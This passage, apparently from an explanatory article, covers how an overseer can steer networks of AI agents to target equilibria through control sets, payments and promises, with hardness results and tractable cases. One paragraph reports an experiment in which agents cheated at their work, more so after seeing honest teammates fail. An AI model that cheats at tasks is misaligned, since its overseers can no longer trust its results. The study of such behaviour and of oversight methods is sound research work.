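An overseer may be able to dictate the actions of a few agents and let the others respond. Polevoy and Schweichhart call a group a direct control set if, once its members play their target actions, every other agent's target action is a best response. The overseer wants the smallest such set or, if some agents are harder to control than others, the set that is easiest to control overall.

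In the model of Huang, Wang and colleagues, moving the central agent alone is always enough to reach the target equilibrium. Each outer agent's payoff depends only on its own action and the central agent's, so once the central agent moves, each outer agent's target action is a best response. After the outer agents follow, the central agent has no reason to change its action either. This works even in the exact-cover games, where the minimum payments are hard to compute. A developer whose coding team really does respond to a coordinator could therefore rewrite the coordinator's instructions and skip the payments.

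The best agent to control may not be the best one to pay. In the four-agent stag hunt, controlling the central agent is enough, but the cheapest option is to pay two of the outer agents.

Without a central agent, finding a small control set can be extremely hard. Polevoy and Schweichhart prove that the problem is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a set within a factor of n^0.99 of the smallest, where n is the number of agents. Controlling any n − 1 agents always works, because the last one then does best to join them, and no fast method can guarantee much better than that.

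Adding agents to a control set can also stop it from working. Suppose eight agents use four servers, two on each, and every agent wants the least crowded server. The overseer wants everyone to move one server along. If it moves the four agents on servers 1 and 3, those servers become empty, and the other four agents can do no better than to move along too. But if it also moves one agent from server 2 to server 3, the agent left on server 2 prefers the empty server 1 to server 3.

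In Vaid's networks, planting silent honest agents as a quarter of the network did not stop the cheating. Seeing honest work fail can encourage agents to cheat. In a separate test, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did after seeing an empty record. When the planted agents posted warnings, cheating in the networks was 12 per cent after three rounds instead of 30.

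### Is computation the main obstacle?

In the three deployments, an overseer would usually meet another obstacle before running out of computing time. The developer of a coding team can rewrite the agents' instructions, so it has little need for payments. A platform can work out a tiered ranking for a few sellers by hand, but cannot be sure the sellers will respond to it. In the marketplace, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. A reward of $2 on every deal would have cost $372, so an organiser could have afforded a crude scheme without searching for the cheapest one. Learning which deals the reward would change would have been harder.

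Conditional promises strengthen this case because they are easy to calculate once the overseer has named a target equilibrium. It is harder to get the agents to believe the promises and to observe what everyone does.

Computation matters more when many varied agents interact on a network and the overseer cannot change the rules, retrain the agents or make credible promises. Companies whose agents trade with one another could form such a network. Anthropic thinks interactions between agents could plausibly come to outnumber those involving people, which would make large networks of this kind more common.

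A network of agents can be hard to steer even when it is easy to describe. For 256 agents, each with two actions and six neighbours, the overseer needs only 32,768 payoffs to describe the network. But if no two agents are alike, there are about 10^61 ways to choose 64 of them to pay or control.

The overseer's problem can still be tractable if the network has a suitable shape. If the links form a tree, as in a strict hierarchy, Polevoy and Schweichhart's method works through it branch by branch to find the cheapest control set. For other networks, they give a fast method that finds a control set costing at most the minimum multiplied by the number of agents that can affect any one agent's payoff. If each agent has six neighbours, that factor is seven, because an agent also affects its own payoff. The guarantee holds only if controlling more agents never makes the others less willing to follow,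 a condition that silent honest agents may not meet.
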